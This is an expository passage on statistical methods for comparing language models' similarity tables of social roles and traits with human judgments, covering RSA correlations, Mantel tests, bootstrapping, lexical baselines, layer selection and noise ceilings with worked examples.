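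Whether the strangers had done something good or bad accounts for much of this contrast. Whether the two actions in a pair were both good, both bad or both neutral explained 72% of the variation on its own. The 13 traits explained just 18% among pairs who had both done something good and 21% among pairs who had both done something bad. The choice of actions probably exaggerated the effect, since 240 of the 300 were clearly moral or immoral and participants knew nothing else about the strangers.

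A role such as nurse is probably more like a celebrity in this respect, because people know a good deal about what nurses do. If so, a few trait scales may miss much of what makes two roles seem alike. Kim and colleagues found that shared gender, race, nationality or industry did not explain most of the links between traits and similarity among celebrities. But their 13 traits left 61% of the variation in similarity unexplained. Some of that is noise in the ratings, and the rest presumably reflects things people know about celebrities that the traits don't cover.

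### Why direct and indirect measures can differ

The distance between the tutor and student profiles is the same in both directions, but the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments can be asymmetric. People are more willing to say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea, because they tend to compare the less prominent thing with the more prominent one. Likewise, a midwife may seem more like a nurse than a nurse seems like a midwife. RSA normally uses one value per pair, so researchers who collect judgments in both directions usually average them and lose the asymmetry.

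Tversky also stressed that similarity depends on context. People comparing roles directly can choose whichever features seem relevant to those roles. But in a profile, each scale has the same weight for every pair, even if people wouldn't think of that scale when comparing the two roles.

People may well rate a doctor and a firefighter much the same, as good, strong and fairly active, which would give the two roles similar affect-control profiles. But a doctor belongs to a hospital and a firefighter to a fire station, so someone arranging roles on a screen might put the doctor next to the nurse and the firefighter next to the police officer.

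*Friend or Foe* (Joseph and Morgan, 2021) describes a problem with relying on feelings alone. In an earlier simulation based on affect control theory, two computer agents both came to believe that one of them was a "conservative" and the other a "great grandmother". Their behaviour fitted the emotional profiles of those labels, but a person would expect a great-grandmother to be interacting with a great-grandchild.

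Joseph and Morgan then asked 78 people to choose labels for characters in short scenes, such as the person a soccer coach was acting toward. One model combined feelings about roles with social traits, such as age and gender, and associations between roles. Its predictions of the share of people choosing each label were off by 10.9 percentage points on average, about half the error of earlier models. People seem to combine these kinds of information too. For example, someone asked whether a doctor is more likely to punch a patient or a trespasser knows that doctors mostly deal with patients, but also that doctors who behave like doctors do not punch them.

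Roles can be closely associated without being very similar. A teacher is closely associated with a student but is more like a tutor. When people rate similarity directly, some may count association as similarity unless the instructions rule it out. Language models' role vectors may partly reflect what the characters talk about, so a model could agree fairly well with people who arrange roles by workplace and much less with affect-control profiles, although both are human data.

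### Whose judgments?

Most studies average the judgments of all their participants, who are often whoever was available. Koch's American raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They are more varied than the students who take part in many psychology experiments, but they all live in one country.

Culture can change the distances between roles considerably. In the ratings that Asghar and colleagues cite, Americans and Japanese both give professors a potency of 1.8, but Americans give students 0.7 and Japanese give them −0.21. The gap in power between professor and student is therefore almost twice as large in Japan, so a model could match only one group of raters on this pair.

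People within one country disagree as well. Koch and colleagues had people in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu rate local groups twice, to separate real differences of opinion from inconsistent answers. Raters' shared views of the groups accounted for 45% of the variation in ratings of agency and 37% for beliefs, but only 12% for warmth. Personal opinions about particular groups accounted for 48% of the variation in warmth. Shared views explained 54% of the variation in ratings of beliefs in Germany and 13% in Tamil Nadu, but people in Tamil Nadu mostly rated castes, while Germans rated groups such as students, pensioners and punks.

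Much of the disagreement about warmth arises because raters see groups as warmer when those groups resemble them in status and beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the estimated warmth score was 5.7 for a group with exactly the rater's own beliefs and 3.2 for one at the opposite extreme. Conservative and progressive raters would therefore tend to produce different maps of the same groups.

Raters sometimes agree more about warmth than about other traits, though. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) asked people how much trust, sociability and competence social media posts expressed towards a target, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people. Average scores from random halves of the raters correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.56 for competence. The raters may have agreed more about trust because they were judging what somebody else had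 written rather than giving their own opinion of the target. Asking people how a role is generally seen, rather than how they see it themselves, might likewise make a similarity table more stable, but the table would then measure something slightly different.

An average can also differ from every individual's judgments. Suppose half the raters put police officers next to firefighters and far from gang members, and the other half do the opposite. The average places police officers midway between the two, so a model that matched it perfectly would disagree with every rater. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with individuals or subgroups, but only if they have enough data from each person. Koch's pair raters each saw about 2.5% of the pairs, which is too few to build individual maps. The arrangement method gives a complete table for each person, but only for the roles that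 person arranged.

Even when people agree, they may be agreeing on a stereotype. Koch's participants were supplying data for a study of stereotypes, and Koch suggests that people might group nurses with maids because they think of both as women's jobs, among other possible reasons. The resulting table would reflect that association along with everything else people believe about the two jobs, and learning the same stereotype from its training text would raise a model's agreement score.

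## How is agreement between model and human similarities calculated and tested?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two columns of dissimilarities between roles, one from people and one from the model. Four roles give only six pairs, few enough to work through by hand with made-up figures.

| Pair | Human | Model | Human rank | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
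| judge and nurse | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| judge and teacher | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| judge and pirate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| nurse and teacher | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| nurse and pirate | 0.85 | 0.90 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| teacher and pirate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation ignores the values and uses only their ranks, with 1 for the most similar pair. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, n is the number of pairs and neither column has ties, then

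ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77

A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs are in the same order in both columns. The judge and the pirate account for half of the total of 8, because people find them the most different pair but they are only the third most different in the model.

### Which correlation?

Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the six points lie to a straight line. Here it is 0.81. Kendall's tau-a compares every two pairs of roles and checks whether the same pair is more different in both columns. Six pairs give 15 comparisons, of which 12 match and 3 don't, so tau-a is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Tau-a is usually lower than the other two coefficients on the same data, so its lower value here doesn't mean less agreement.

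Pearson's correlation makes sense if equal steps in one table should match equal steps in the other, which there is seldom reason to expect of cosine distances and nine-point ratings. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations to avoid assuming a straight-line relationship. The choice often matters little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain scans with vision and language models, and switching from Pearson to Spearman gave almost the same map of agreement across brain regions (the two maps correlated at 0.99).

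The choice of correlation coefficient matters more when one of the tables contains many ties. Suppose a second model only separates the pirate from the other roles, with a dissimilarity of 1 for the three pairs that include the pirate and 0 for the other three. This model has a higher correlation with the human column than the first model on both Spearman's coefficient (0.88 against 0.77) and Pearson's (0.86 against 0.81), even though it contains no information about how judges, nurses and teachers differ. Tau-a is 0.60 for both models, because a tie adds nothing to the score but still counts among the 15 comparisons.

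Nili and colleagues found the same problem in simulated brain data for 92 images. Two tables that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher on Spearman's correlation than the table that had generated the data. The generating table scored highest when they used tau-a. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* therefore uses tau-a to compare neural networks and category models with people's similarity judgments. Tau-a is slow to compute for large tables, so Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, suggest instead using the average Spearman correlation that would result from breaking ties at random. This average is 0.77 for both models in the example.

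### Noise makes roles look further apart

Adding the same amount to every distance in a table changes none of these correlations. This is useful because noise adds to measured distances. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* that even if two true activity patterns are identical, their measured versions will differ, so the measured distance will be above zero. For squared straight-line distances, the average excess is the variance of the noise in the difference between the two patterns.

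The comparison can be distorted when some roles' vectors are noisier than others. If the torturer's vector rests on very few answers, every squared distance to it will be too large, making the torturer look less similar to the other roles than it is. Noise also pulls cosines towards zero, which makes similar roles look less similar and opposite roles look less opposite. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data with no signal, only noise that was slightly correlated between neighbouring conditions. The usual method favoured the same one of two candidate models in 76.8% of the simulations, rather than the expected 50%.

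They solve this by splitting the data. A researcher could compute the difference between nurse and torturer separately from each half of the answers, multiply the two differences number by number and add up the products. Because chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, they cancel out on average, so the estimate averages zero when the true distance is zero. Splitting also makes the estimate less precise. With two halves, the variance doubles for pairs whose true distance is zero, but this increase shrinks as the number of parts grows.

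### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA starts from a table of dot products, the numerators in the cosine formula, rather than a table of distances. It centres each network's table so that every row and column averages zero, then takes the cosine between the two tables.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that the standard form of CKA is the same as RSA with squared straight-line distances, provided that RSA centres its tables too and compares them by their cosine. The reason is that the squared distance between vectors u and v is

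‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v)

The first term is constant along each row of the table and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves the centred dot product multiplied by −2. Multiplying both tables by the same number doesn't change the cosine between them.

Without centring, the cosine between two distance tables is misleadingly high, because distances are never negative. Williams gives an example with three points in a plane for which CKA is 0 but the uncentred score is about 1/3, its minimum. Pearson's correlation avoids this by subtracting each table's overall average, but it does not subtract each role's own average, so it can differ from CKA. For the four roles, treating the dissimilarities as squared distances gives a CKA of 0.96, while the Pearson correlation is 0.81. A CKA score from one paper is therefore not comparable with a correlation from another.

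Limited sampling can also bias CKA estimates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual estimates correct for the limited number of items but not for recording only some of the neurons. A researcher can avoid this second bias on the model's side by recording every value in a layer.

### Testing for any relation at all

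Two unrelated similarity tables will rarely correlate at exactly zero, so researchers need to know how large a correlation chance could produce. The textbook test for a correlation assumes independent observations. Twenty roles make 190 pairs, and with 190 independent observations, a correlation above about 0.14 would be significant. But the pairs are not independent, because each role appears in 19 of them. If the vector for "nurse" is slightly off, all 19 of its distances shift together, so the 190 values contain much less information than 190 independent values would.

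The Mantel test, which the statistician Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to study clusters of cancer cases, avoids this problem by shuffling roles instead of pairs. The researcher keeps the human table as it is and randomly reassigns the role names in the model's table, so that the row and column for the nurse might now carry the pirate's name. This preserves how the distances in the model's table relate to one another but breaks any link with the human table. The researcher then recomputes the correlation and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled tables that correlate with the human table at least as strongly as the real one does.

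Four roles have only 24 possible orders, including the original, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, or 0.042. In the example, four of the 24 orders give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.77, so the p-value is 0.17. Swapping the model's judge and nurse raises the correlation to 0.94. All six orders that leave the pirate in place give at least 0.60, while none of the other 18 gives more than 0.49. Nearly all of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the pirate being far from everyone else in both tables.

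Seven roles can be put in 5,040 possible orders, and 20 roles in more than two billion billion. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for this test. With long lists, researchers use a random sample of orders. Geng and colleagues had 385 trait scales, which form 73,920 pairs. Their shuffled correlations averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and their observed correlation of 0.765 was more than 200 standard deviations above that average.

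The 0.0037 measures how much the correlation would vary if the two tables were unrelated, so it is not a margin of error for the 0.765. The test can only reject the possibility that the tables are unrelated. It doesn't show how much the correlation would change with other traits or other raters.

The hypothesis that the two tables are unrelated is also easy to reject. Schütt and colleagues note that even very different systems tend to give positively correlated tables, because items that are physically very similar are similar in almost any system. For roles, a model whose similarities reflected little more than vocabulary would probably place the nurse near the doctor and pass the test.

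The test can also be too lenient. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011), Guillot and Rousset explain that shuffling is valid only if the items are interchangeable when there is no relation. Their examples are geographical. Rainfall and the frequency of a gene may both change gradually across a region for unrelated reasons, so nearby places are alike in both. Shuffling the places destroys the gradual pattern in one table, so the shuffled correlations vary much less than correlations between two gradual but unrelated patterns would. In simulations with strong patterns of this kind, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 25% to 40% of the time with 50 places, and up to 55% with 200.

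Lists of roles have neighbourhoods too, such as medical jobs, criminals and mythical creatures. Two unrelated properties could each have similar values within a neighbourhood, so shuffling the list would again underestimate how often they correlate by chance. This is unlikely to matter for a result 200 standard deviations from zero, but a correlation of 0.1 with a small p-value deserves much less trust.

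### New roles and new raters

Researchers usually want to claim that a model's similarities among roles match human judgments in general, not only for these 40 roles and 20 raters. To support that claim, they need to estimate how much the correlation would vary if they repeated the study with different roles and raters.

The standard tool is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws 20 raters at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, so some people count more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the correlation and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. The variance of the results estimates how much the correlation depends on who took part. Roles can be drawn the same way, but if "nurse" comes up twice, the table includes the distance between that role and itself. Schütt and colleagues leave those entries out because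 the distance is zero for both people and model, which would inflate the agreement.

Drawing raters and roles at the same time seems the obvious way to cover both, but it overestimates the uncertainty. Let R be the variance due to the choice of raters, C the variance due to the choice of roles and E the remaining noise, including any quirks of how particular people judge particular roles. The true variance between repeated studies is R + C + E. Schütt and colleagues showed that the three bootstraps give approximately:

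- raters only: R + E
- roles only: C + E
- both together: R + C + 3E

The noise enters once through the raters, once through the roles and once through their combination. Since the single bootstraps also contain it, a little algebra removes the excess:

2 × (raters only + roles only) − both = 2(R + C + 2E) − (R + C + 3E) = R + C + E

Suppose that, in units of 0.0001, R is 1, C is 4 and E is 2. The true variance is then 7, which makes the standard error of the correlation about 0.026. The single bootstraps give variances of 3 and 6. The combined bootstrap gives 11, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.033. The corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. In real data each term is an estimate, so the corrected variance could be negative. Schütt and colleagues therefore keep it at or above the larger of the two single-bootstrap variances and at or below the combined one. Their exact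 formula also includes factors such as 20/19 for 20 raters, which approach 1 as the sample grows.

Ignoring the choice of items altogether is much worse than using the uncorrected version, which is only overcautious. In one simulation, Schütt and colleagues made two models that were equally good over 1,000 items and then tested them on a smaller random selection. One model always does a little better on any particular selection. Tests that allowed only for differences between people produced false alarms because of this chance difference, at a rate that rose with the number of people and reached 60% with 40. Adding raters makes the result more certain for the roles in the study, but not for other roles.

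The corrected method was accurate in their simulations with at least about 20 people and 40 items. It assumes that the tested roles are a random sample of the roles the researcher cares about, which is hard to defend for a list that a language model helped to write. Sometimes researchers don't need to generalize beyond the items they test. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that covered all five fingers. Similarly, a company whose product offers 12 fixed characters could test those 12 and claim nothing about others. The published method also compares a model with each person's own table, which pair-rating studies like Koch's can't supply. Researchers could still resample the raters and rebuild the average table each time, but they would need to check that the correction works for that design.

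The bootstrap can also test which of two candidates, such as a language model and a simple word-based table, is closer to the human table. Nili and colleagues warn against shuffling labels for this purpose, because shuffling simulates a case where neither candidate is related to the human table. The comparison needs to test whether both are related to it equally well.

### Agreement that comes from word meaning

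A language model could match human similarity judgments simply because words such as "nurse" and "doctor" appear in similar sentences. To check for this, researchers build a third table, the lexical baseline, from the role names alone. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words around it, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, for its baseline.

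A partial correlation then estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for the baseline. If r is the correlation between the human and model tables, a the correlation between the human table and the baseline, and b the correlation between the model table and the baseline, the formula is

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.60, a = 0.50 and b = 0.70, the result is 0.25/0.618, or 0.40, which is about a third lower than the original correlation.

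The result depends heavily on the baseline. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the similarities between 5,000 nouns inside eight language models with similarities from other sources. On average, FastText correlated with the models at 0.20 and BERT at 0.11, while the average of the other language models reached 0.74. Modern models evidently contain a lot of information about words that the older baselines lack, and subtracting FastText would leave most of it in place. A stricter baseline would be the same model's activations for the word "nurse" in an ordinary sentence, with no role-play. But the way people use the word reflects some of what they know about nurses, so a very strong baseline may also remove real knowledge of the role.

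Partial correlations have the same weakness as the Mantel test. Guillot and Rousset found that controlling for a table of geographical distances left the false alarm rate nearly as high as before, because subtracting a straight-line trend leaves most of the gradual pattern in the data. In a simulation based on a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, the rate was 27.5% instead of 5%. Researchers still disagree about when the test is usable. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) describes the jackknife, an alternative that requires no shuffling. It recomputes the partial correlation with one item left out at a time and uses the spread of the results to judge significance.

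Near-synonyms raise a similar concern. If a list includes both "doctor" and "physician", the model and humans can easily agree that the two are similar. To address this, Geng and colleagues linked any two trait scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively. They grouped all the scales connected by a chain of such links and dropped every pair within a group, which left 58,623 of the 73,920 pairs. This removes more than synonyms, since the first and last scales in a chain may not be very similar. For that many pairs to be dropped, at least one group must have contained more than 80 scales, far too many to all mean the same thing. The method is therefore a fairly strict test of whether agreement holds without the easiest pairs, though agreement on the remaining pairs can still come from word meaning.

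### Choosing the best layer

Researchers can compute a separate similarity table for every layer or attention head in a model. If they tested 28 independent layers at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 76%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true risk is lower, but a search over hundreds of heads would still probably produce at least one.

A maximum-statistic test corrects for the search for the best layer by repeating that search on shuffled data. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new order of role names to every layer's table, computes each table's correlation with the human table and keeps only the highest. The highest correlation in the real data then has to exceed these shuffled maximums. If the layers are nearly identical, the maximums will be barely higher than for a single layer, so the correction will be mild. It becomes stricter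 as the layers differ more. The researcher doesn't have to work out how many independent tests there were.

This corrects the p-value but not the correlation, which is probably still too high because the researcher picked the layer partly on the basis of chance variation in the data. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the layer using some of the data and measure agreement on the rest. Schütt and colleagues treat such a set of tables as a single flexible model. Under their approach, the researcher must select a table using some of the people and items, then test how well it predicts different people's judgments of different items.

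The split has to be made by role rather than by pair. If the nurse–judge pair helped to choose the layer, the nurse–pirate pair is not fully new, since both depend on the same nurse vector. Schiekiera and colleagues put 80% of their words in one set and 20% in the other, and used only pairs with both words in the same set. They also computed the average vector for centring from the first set alone. With 275 roles, this method would leave 24,090 pairs for choosing a layer and 1,485 for testing it, and would discard the 12,100 pairs with one role in each set. Results vary with the split, so Schütt and colleagues average over more than one split.

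Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer beforehand. Geng and colleagues searched for the best layer, but Chen and colleagues had already selected that same layer in the same model for unrelated traits. The correlation with human ratings was also significant at every layer that Geng and colleagues reported. The search therefore probably contributed little to their result, although it may have slightly inflated the peak correlation.

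### When two groups produce the whole correlation

The pirate in the first example was a small case of a much larger problem. Suppose a list contains ten professions and ten fantastical beings. People see any two professions or any two beings as fairly similar, and a profession and a being as very different. The model's distances show the same split but are otherwise unrelated to human judgment. It might place the nurse next to the judge, and the ghost next to the dragon, for no reason that a person would recognize.

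To put numbers on this, give every pair within a group a dissimilarity of 0 and every pair from different groups a dissimilarity of 1. Then add random noise with a variance of 0.1 to each table separately. Of the 190 pairs, 90 are within a group and 100 are between groups. The variance that comes from the split is

(100/190) × (90/190) = 0.249

Both tables share this part and nothing else, so the expected correlation is

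0.249 / (0.249 + 0.1) = 0.71

The expected correlation is 0 both within the professions and within the beings. Even if the model's finer differences were the exact reverse of the human ones, the overall correlation would still be (0.249 − 0.1)/0.349, or 0.43.

The Mantel test would not reveal this problem, because the tables really are related. Only one in 92,378 ways of reassigning the names keeps the two groups intact, so the p-value would be tiny. A rank correlation wouldn't help either, since the split also largely determines the ranks. Resampling roles would show only that the split is likely to recur on similar lists.

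Real role lists come close to this, since Lu and colleagues' first component also separates fantastical characters from office professions. A model could therefore correlate highly with human judgments over all 275 roles by matching them on this contrast and little else. That would be real agreement, but it wouldn't show whether the model puts sensible professions closest to the nurse.

One remedy is to control for the split with another table, which has 0 for two roles in the same group and 1 otherwise. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes using the same kind of table to test whether bacteria from the same habitat are genetically alike. In the example, the model and human tables should each correlate with the split at about 0.845. Since 0.845² is 0.71, the same as the correlation between the two tables, the partial correlation is zero, which correctly shows that they share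 nothing else. This only works for groups the researcher thought of. The professions may also divide into caring and legal jobs, and that division could produce another misleading correlation.

Recomputing the correlation within each group is a more informative remedy. Schiekiera and colleagues did this for 21 categories of noun, such as plants, food and feelings. For significance tests, shuffling names only within groups preserves the split between groups, so the test is for agreement beyond that split. Ten roles make only 45 pairs, so the estimates will be rough, and studies that plan within-group comparisons need longer lists. Within-group correlations tend to be lower even for a good model, because the differences are smaller relative to the noise. The noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest agreement the data allow, should therefore also be calculated within groups.

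When a list mixes different groups of roles, such as occupations like nurse and supernatural beings like ghost, the overall correlation can't show whether the model's similarities match human judgments in detail or only separate the groups. Studies need to report the correlation within each group, and to choose the groups before anyone looks at the model's similarity scores.

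## How much agreement could there be at most?

Whether a correlation of 0.6 between a model's similarity table and a human one is good depends on how noisy the human ratings are. If a second group of people would also match the first at only 0.6, the model does as well as new raters would. If the second group would match the first at 0.99, noise explains almost none of the model's shortfall. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the average correlation a perfect model would reach given this noise.

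### How noise lowers a correlation

Every entry in a measured table is a true value plus an error. A table's reliability is the share of the variation between its entries that comes from the true values. Errors in people's ratings normally have nothing to do with errors in a model's activations, so on average they don't make the two tables vary together. But they do spread out the entries of each table, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result is

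observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

If the true correlation between the human and model tables were 1, the observed correlation would on average equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities, called the attenuation ceiling. With a human reliability of 0.99 and a model reliability of 0.80, the ceiling is √0.792, or 0.89. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.63 by this ceiling gives an estimated true correlation of 0.71, which means the tables share about half of their reliable variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50). If both reliabilities were 0.65, the ceiling would be 0.65, and the same observed correlation would mean almost perfect agreement.

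### Estimating reliability from halves

To estimate the reliability of human data, researchers usually divide the raters into two random halves, build a table from each half and correlate the two tables. They often repeat this with many random splits and average the results. The average is the split-half reliability, and it is too low for the full data because each table comes from only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the halves, then

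reliability of the full data = 2r / (1 + r)

The formula follows from how errors average out. Suppose the true values in each half have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of e, so r = 1/(1 + e). Averaging the two halves keeps the true values but cuts the error variance to e/2, which gives a reliability of 1/(1 + e/2). When r is 0.6, e is 0.67 and the full data have a reliability of 0.75.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) treats the agreement between two random halves of its raters as an upper bound for the models. But a model can exceed that bound if researchers compare it with the average of all the raters. When the halves correlate at 0.6, a perfect model would correlate with the full average at √0.75, or about 0.87. A model that reached 0.7 would seem to have beaten human agreement, though it would still be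 well below the ceiling of 0.87.

With enough raters, trait similarities computed from human ratings can be almost free of noise. Geng and colleagues randomly divided 3.4 million rating sessions in half 100 times, and the tables of trait similarities from the two halves correlated at 0.998 on average. The underlying ratings of fictional characters were less reliable, with an average split-half correlation of 0.865 for a single trait. The tables are more reliable because each entry compares two traits over as many as 2,000 characters, so errors about individual characters mostly cancel out. The remaining noise shrinks all the entries towards zero by similar proportions, which hardly changes the pattern of similarities.

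### Predicting one person or the average

When each person supplies a complete table, as in the arrangement task, researchers can measure how well a model predicts individuals. Nili and colleagues proposed two bounds for this case. The upper bound is the mean correlation between each person's table and the average of all the tables. The lower bound is calculated the same way, except that each average excludes the table it is compared with.

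No table can have a higher mean correlation with these particular people's tables than the upper bound, because the group average lies at the centre of their tables. But the group average also contains their errors, so a perfect model, which would have only the true values, would usually score lower. The lower bound is too low because the average of a limited number of other people is noisy, so a perfect model's expected score lies between the two bounds.

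Suppose any two people's tables correlate at 0.25, and everything they don't share is unrelated between people. A perfect model would then correlate with each person's table at √0.25, or 0.50. If w is the correlation between two people and n is the number of people, the bounds are approximately

upper bound = √(w + (1 − w)/n)

lower bound = w / √(w + (1 − w)/(n − 1))

| People | Lower bound | Upper bound | Perfect model's correlation with the group average |
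|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Adding people narrows the bounds around 0.50 but doesn't raise the ceiling for predicting individuals, because individuals still differ from one another as much as before. The ceiling for predicting the group average, however, rises toward 1. A model that scored 0.50 would therefore be as good as possible at predicting individuals but poor at predicting the group average.

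Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, report a result that can be described as either half the ceiling or a fifth of the reliable variation. They used recordings of electrical brain activity from 61 people who looked at 55 street scenes in Berlin, and compared the similarities between scenes in the brain data with those in image-recognition models. The best model correlated at 0.098 with individual participants and at 0.390 with their average. The lower bound of the ceiling for individuals was 0.193, so the model reached 51% of it. For the average, the split-half correlation was 0.578, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.732. Dividing 0.390 by √0.732 gives 0.456, and squaring that gives 21% of the reliable variation.

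Tan and Deng use the lower bound because noise inflates the upper one. If people's tables had nothing in common, w would be 0, but the upper bound would still be 1/√n, which is 0.128 for 61 people. Tan and Deng found exactly that value in brain activity from before each picture appeared, when the scenes could not yet have affected it. The lower bound for the same period was 0.000.

A ceiling also has to use the same correlation coefficient as the model's score. Dividing a tau-a score by a Spearman ceiling, for example, would understate the agreement. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the lower bound next to the uncorrected correlations instead of dividing one by the other, so readers can see both.

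### The model's table is noisy too

An image-recognition model computes the same numbers every time it processes a picture, so Tan and Deng could treat its table as free of measurement noise. Role vectors can vary because they come from sampled answers to particular questions under particular prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked less well for behaviours where the activation differences from single examples pointed in inconsistent directions. The model's similarities can even be noisier than the human data. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found reliabilities of at least 0.985 for survey data on demographic groups, but as low as 0.72 for a model's similarities between the same groups when the wording of the prompts changed.

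Researchers can split the model's data as they would split raters, but the result depends on whether they split answers, questions or prompts. If they divided Lu and colleagues' 1,200 answers for a role at random, both halves would contain all five prompts and nearly all 240 questions, so any quirk of a prompt would appear in both tables and count as reliable. Putting a different 120 questions in each half would also show how much the choice of questions matters, and using different prompts in each half would show how much the prompts' wording matters.

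Stricter splits usually give a lower reliability, which lowers the ceiling and raises the corrected correlation. Researchers could therefore make their model look better by picking a stricter split, so the choice should depend on what they are claiming. If the claim is about how a model represents nurses in general, variation caused by the prompt's wording is noise. If a company always uses the same prompt, the effect of that prompt is part of what it wants to measure.

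Unequal noise can also make comparisons between models unfair. Nili and colleagues warn against formally comparing candidates whose tables are not equally noisy. A language model that often refuses to play roles will have a noisier table, so it could score lower than another model even if its true similarities were just as human-like.

### What this means for the trait result

Geng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.765 between one model's trait similarities and people's. The human reliability was 0.998, so nearly all the correction depends on the reliability of the model's table. If that were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be about 0.81, and the tables would share about 65% of their reliable variation. If it were 0.7, the corrected correlation would be about 0.92, and the shared variation about 84%.

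Geng and colleagues don't report a reliability for the model's whole table, but they did rebuild it from narrower selections of the same answers, such as the ten that expressed each pole most strongly. For the 112 traits that had enough answers for every selection, the new tables correlated with the original at 0.958 or higher. But the selections overlap and so share much of their noise, and these correlations are probably higher than independent samples would give.

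We can roughly estimate the reliability of the model's table from vectors for the same trait that were built from different pairs of characters. Two such vectors have a median correlation of 0.595. With r = 0.595 and k = 5, the Spearman–Brown formula, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives a reliability of about 0.88 for an average of five vectors. The human table was much more reliable than the ratings for single traits. If the same holds for the model, its table may have a reliability of 0.9 or higher, and the corrected correlation would be no more than about 0.81. Noise would then not fully explain the difference between the model and people. However, all five vectors for a trait come from the same ten scenarios, so this estimate ignores any noise from the choice of scenarios. A second table built from new scenarios and characters would show how reliable the model's table is.

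### Splitting the activations instead

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a related measure that needs only one model and one set of vectors. Feature-split stability, which Raju calls Shesha, divides the numbers in each vector into two random halves. For a vector of 3,584 numbers, each half would have 1,792. The method builds a table of cosine distances from each half, computes the Spearman correlation between the two tables, and averages the result over 30 random splits. A high value means that the two halves give much the same similarities.

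Comparing two halves of a model's units is useful to anyone who plans to analyse only some of them, but it can't replace reliability in the attenuation formula. If the nurse's answers happened to be mostly about night shifts, this would probably affect numbers throughout the vector, and both halves would then give the same misleading position for the nurse.

The measure also depends on the vectors' coordinate system. In one of Raju's simulations, rotating a set of vectors lowered their stability from 0.903 to about zero, even though rotation doesn't change the results of representational similarity analysis (RSA). Low feature-split stability is therefore not evidence of a low noise ceiling.

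### When the experiment creates the agreement

People's tables can agree for reasons unrelated to the items. In the street-scene experiment, every participant saw the same 28 scenes in one block and the other 28 in a second block. If something such as tiredness changed everyone's brain activity in a similar way between blocks, scenes from different blocks would look less alike in every participant's table. This would raise the agreement between participants, and therefore the noise ceiling.

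Tan and Deng tested this with a table that recorded only whether two scenes were in the same block, and nothing about the pictures themselves. It still correlated with the brain data at 0.22, which was 78% of the lower bound of 0.281. When they subtracted each block's average response from the data, the correlation fell to −0.01 and the lower bound fell to 0.193, so almost a third of the apparent ceiling had come from the order of the experiment.

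The same could happen with ratings of roles. If every rater judged the professions on one page and the mythical creatures on the next, raters who became more generous as they went along would all distort the table in the same way. This would inflate the ceiling and make a good model look worse than it is, unless the model's table happened to contain the same division, in which case the accidental match would raise the model's score. Giving each rater a different random order largely prevents this, because order effects then vary between people and count as noise.

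A model's table can have the same problem. Roles with too few usable answers in one half of the data will usually have too few in the other half as well. Noise then makes those roles look too far from other roles in both tables, which raises the apparent reliability unless the researcher corrects the distances for it.

### What reaching the ceiling leaves open

Schütt and colleagues explain that if a model is not significantly below the ceiling, it can't be rejected on the current data, but more data might still reveal its faults. This matters most when the ceiling is low or uncertain. With five raters in the example above, the bounds run from 0.38 to 0.63, and many mediocre models would fall between them. Even wrong models can reach the ceiling. In Nili and colleagues' simulation, the two category tables that scored higher than the true one on Spearman's correlation also fell within the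 ceiling range.

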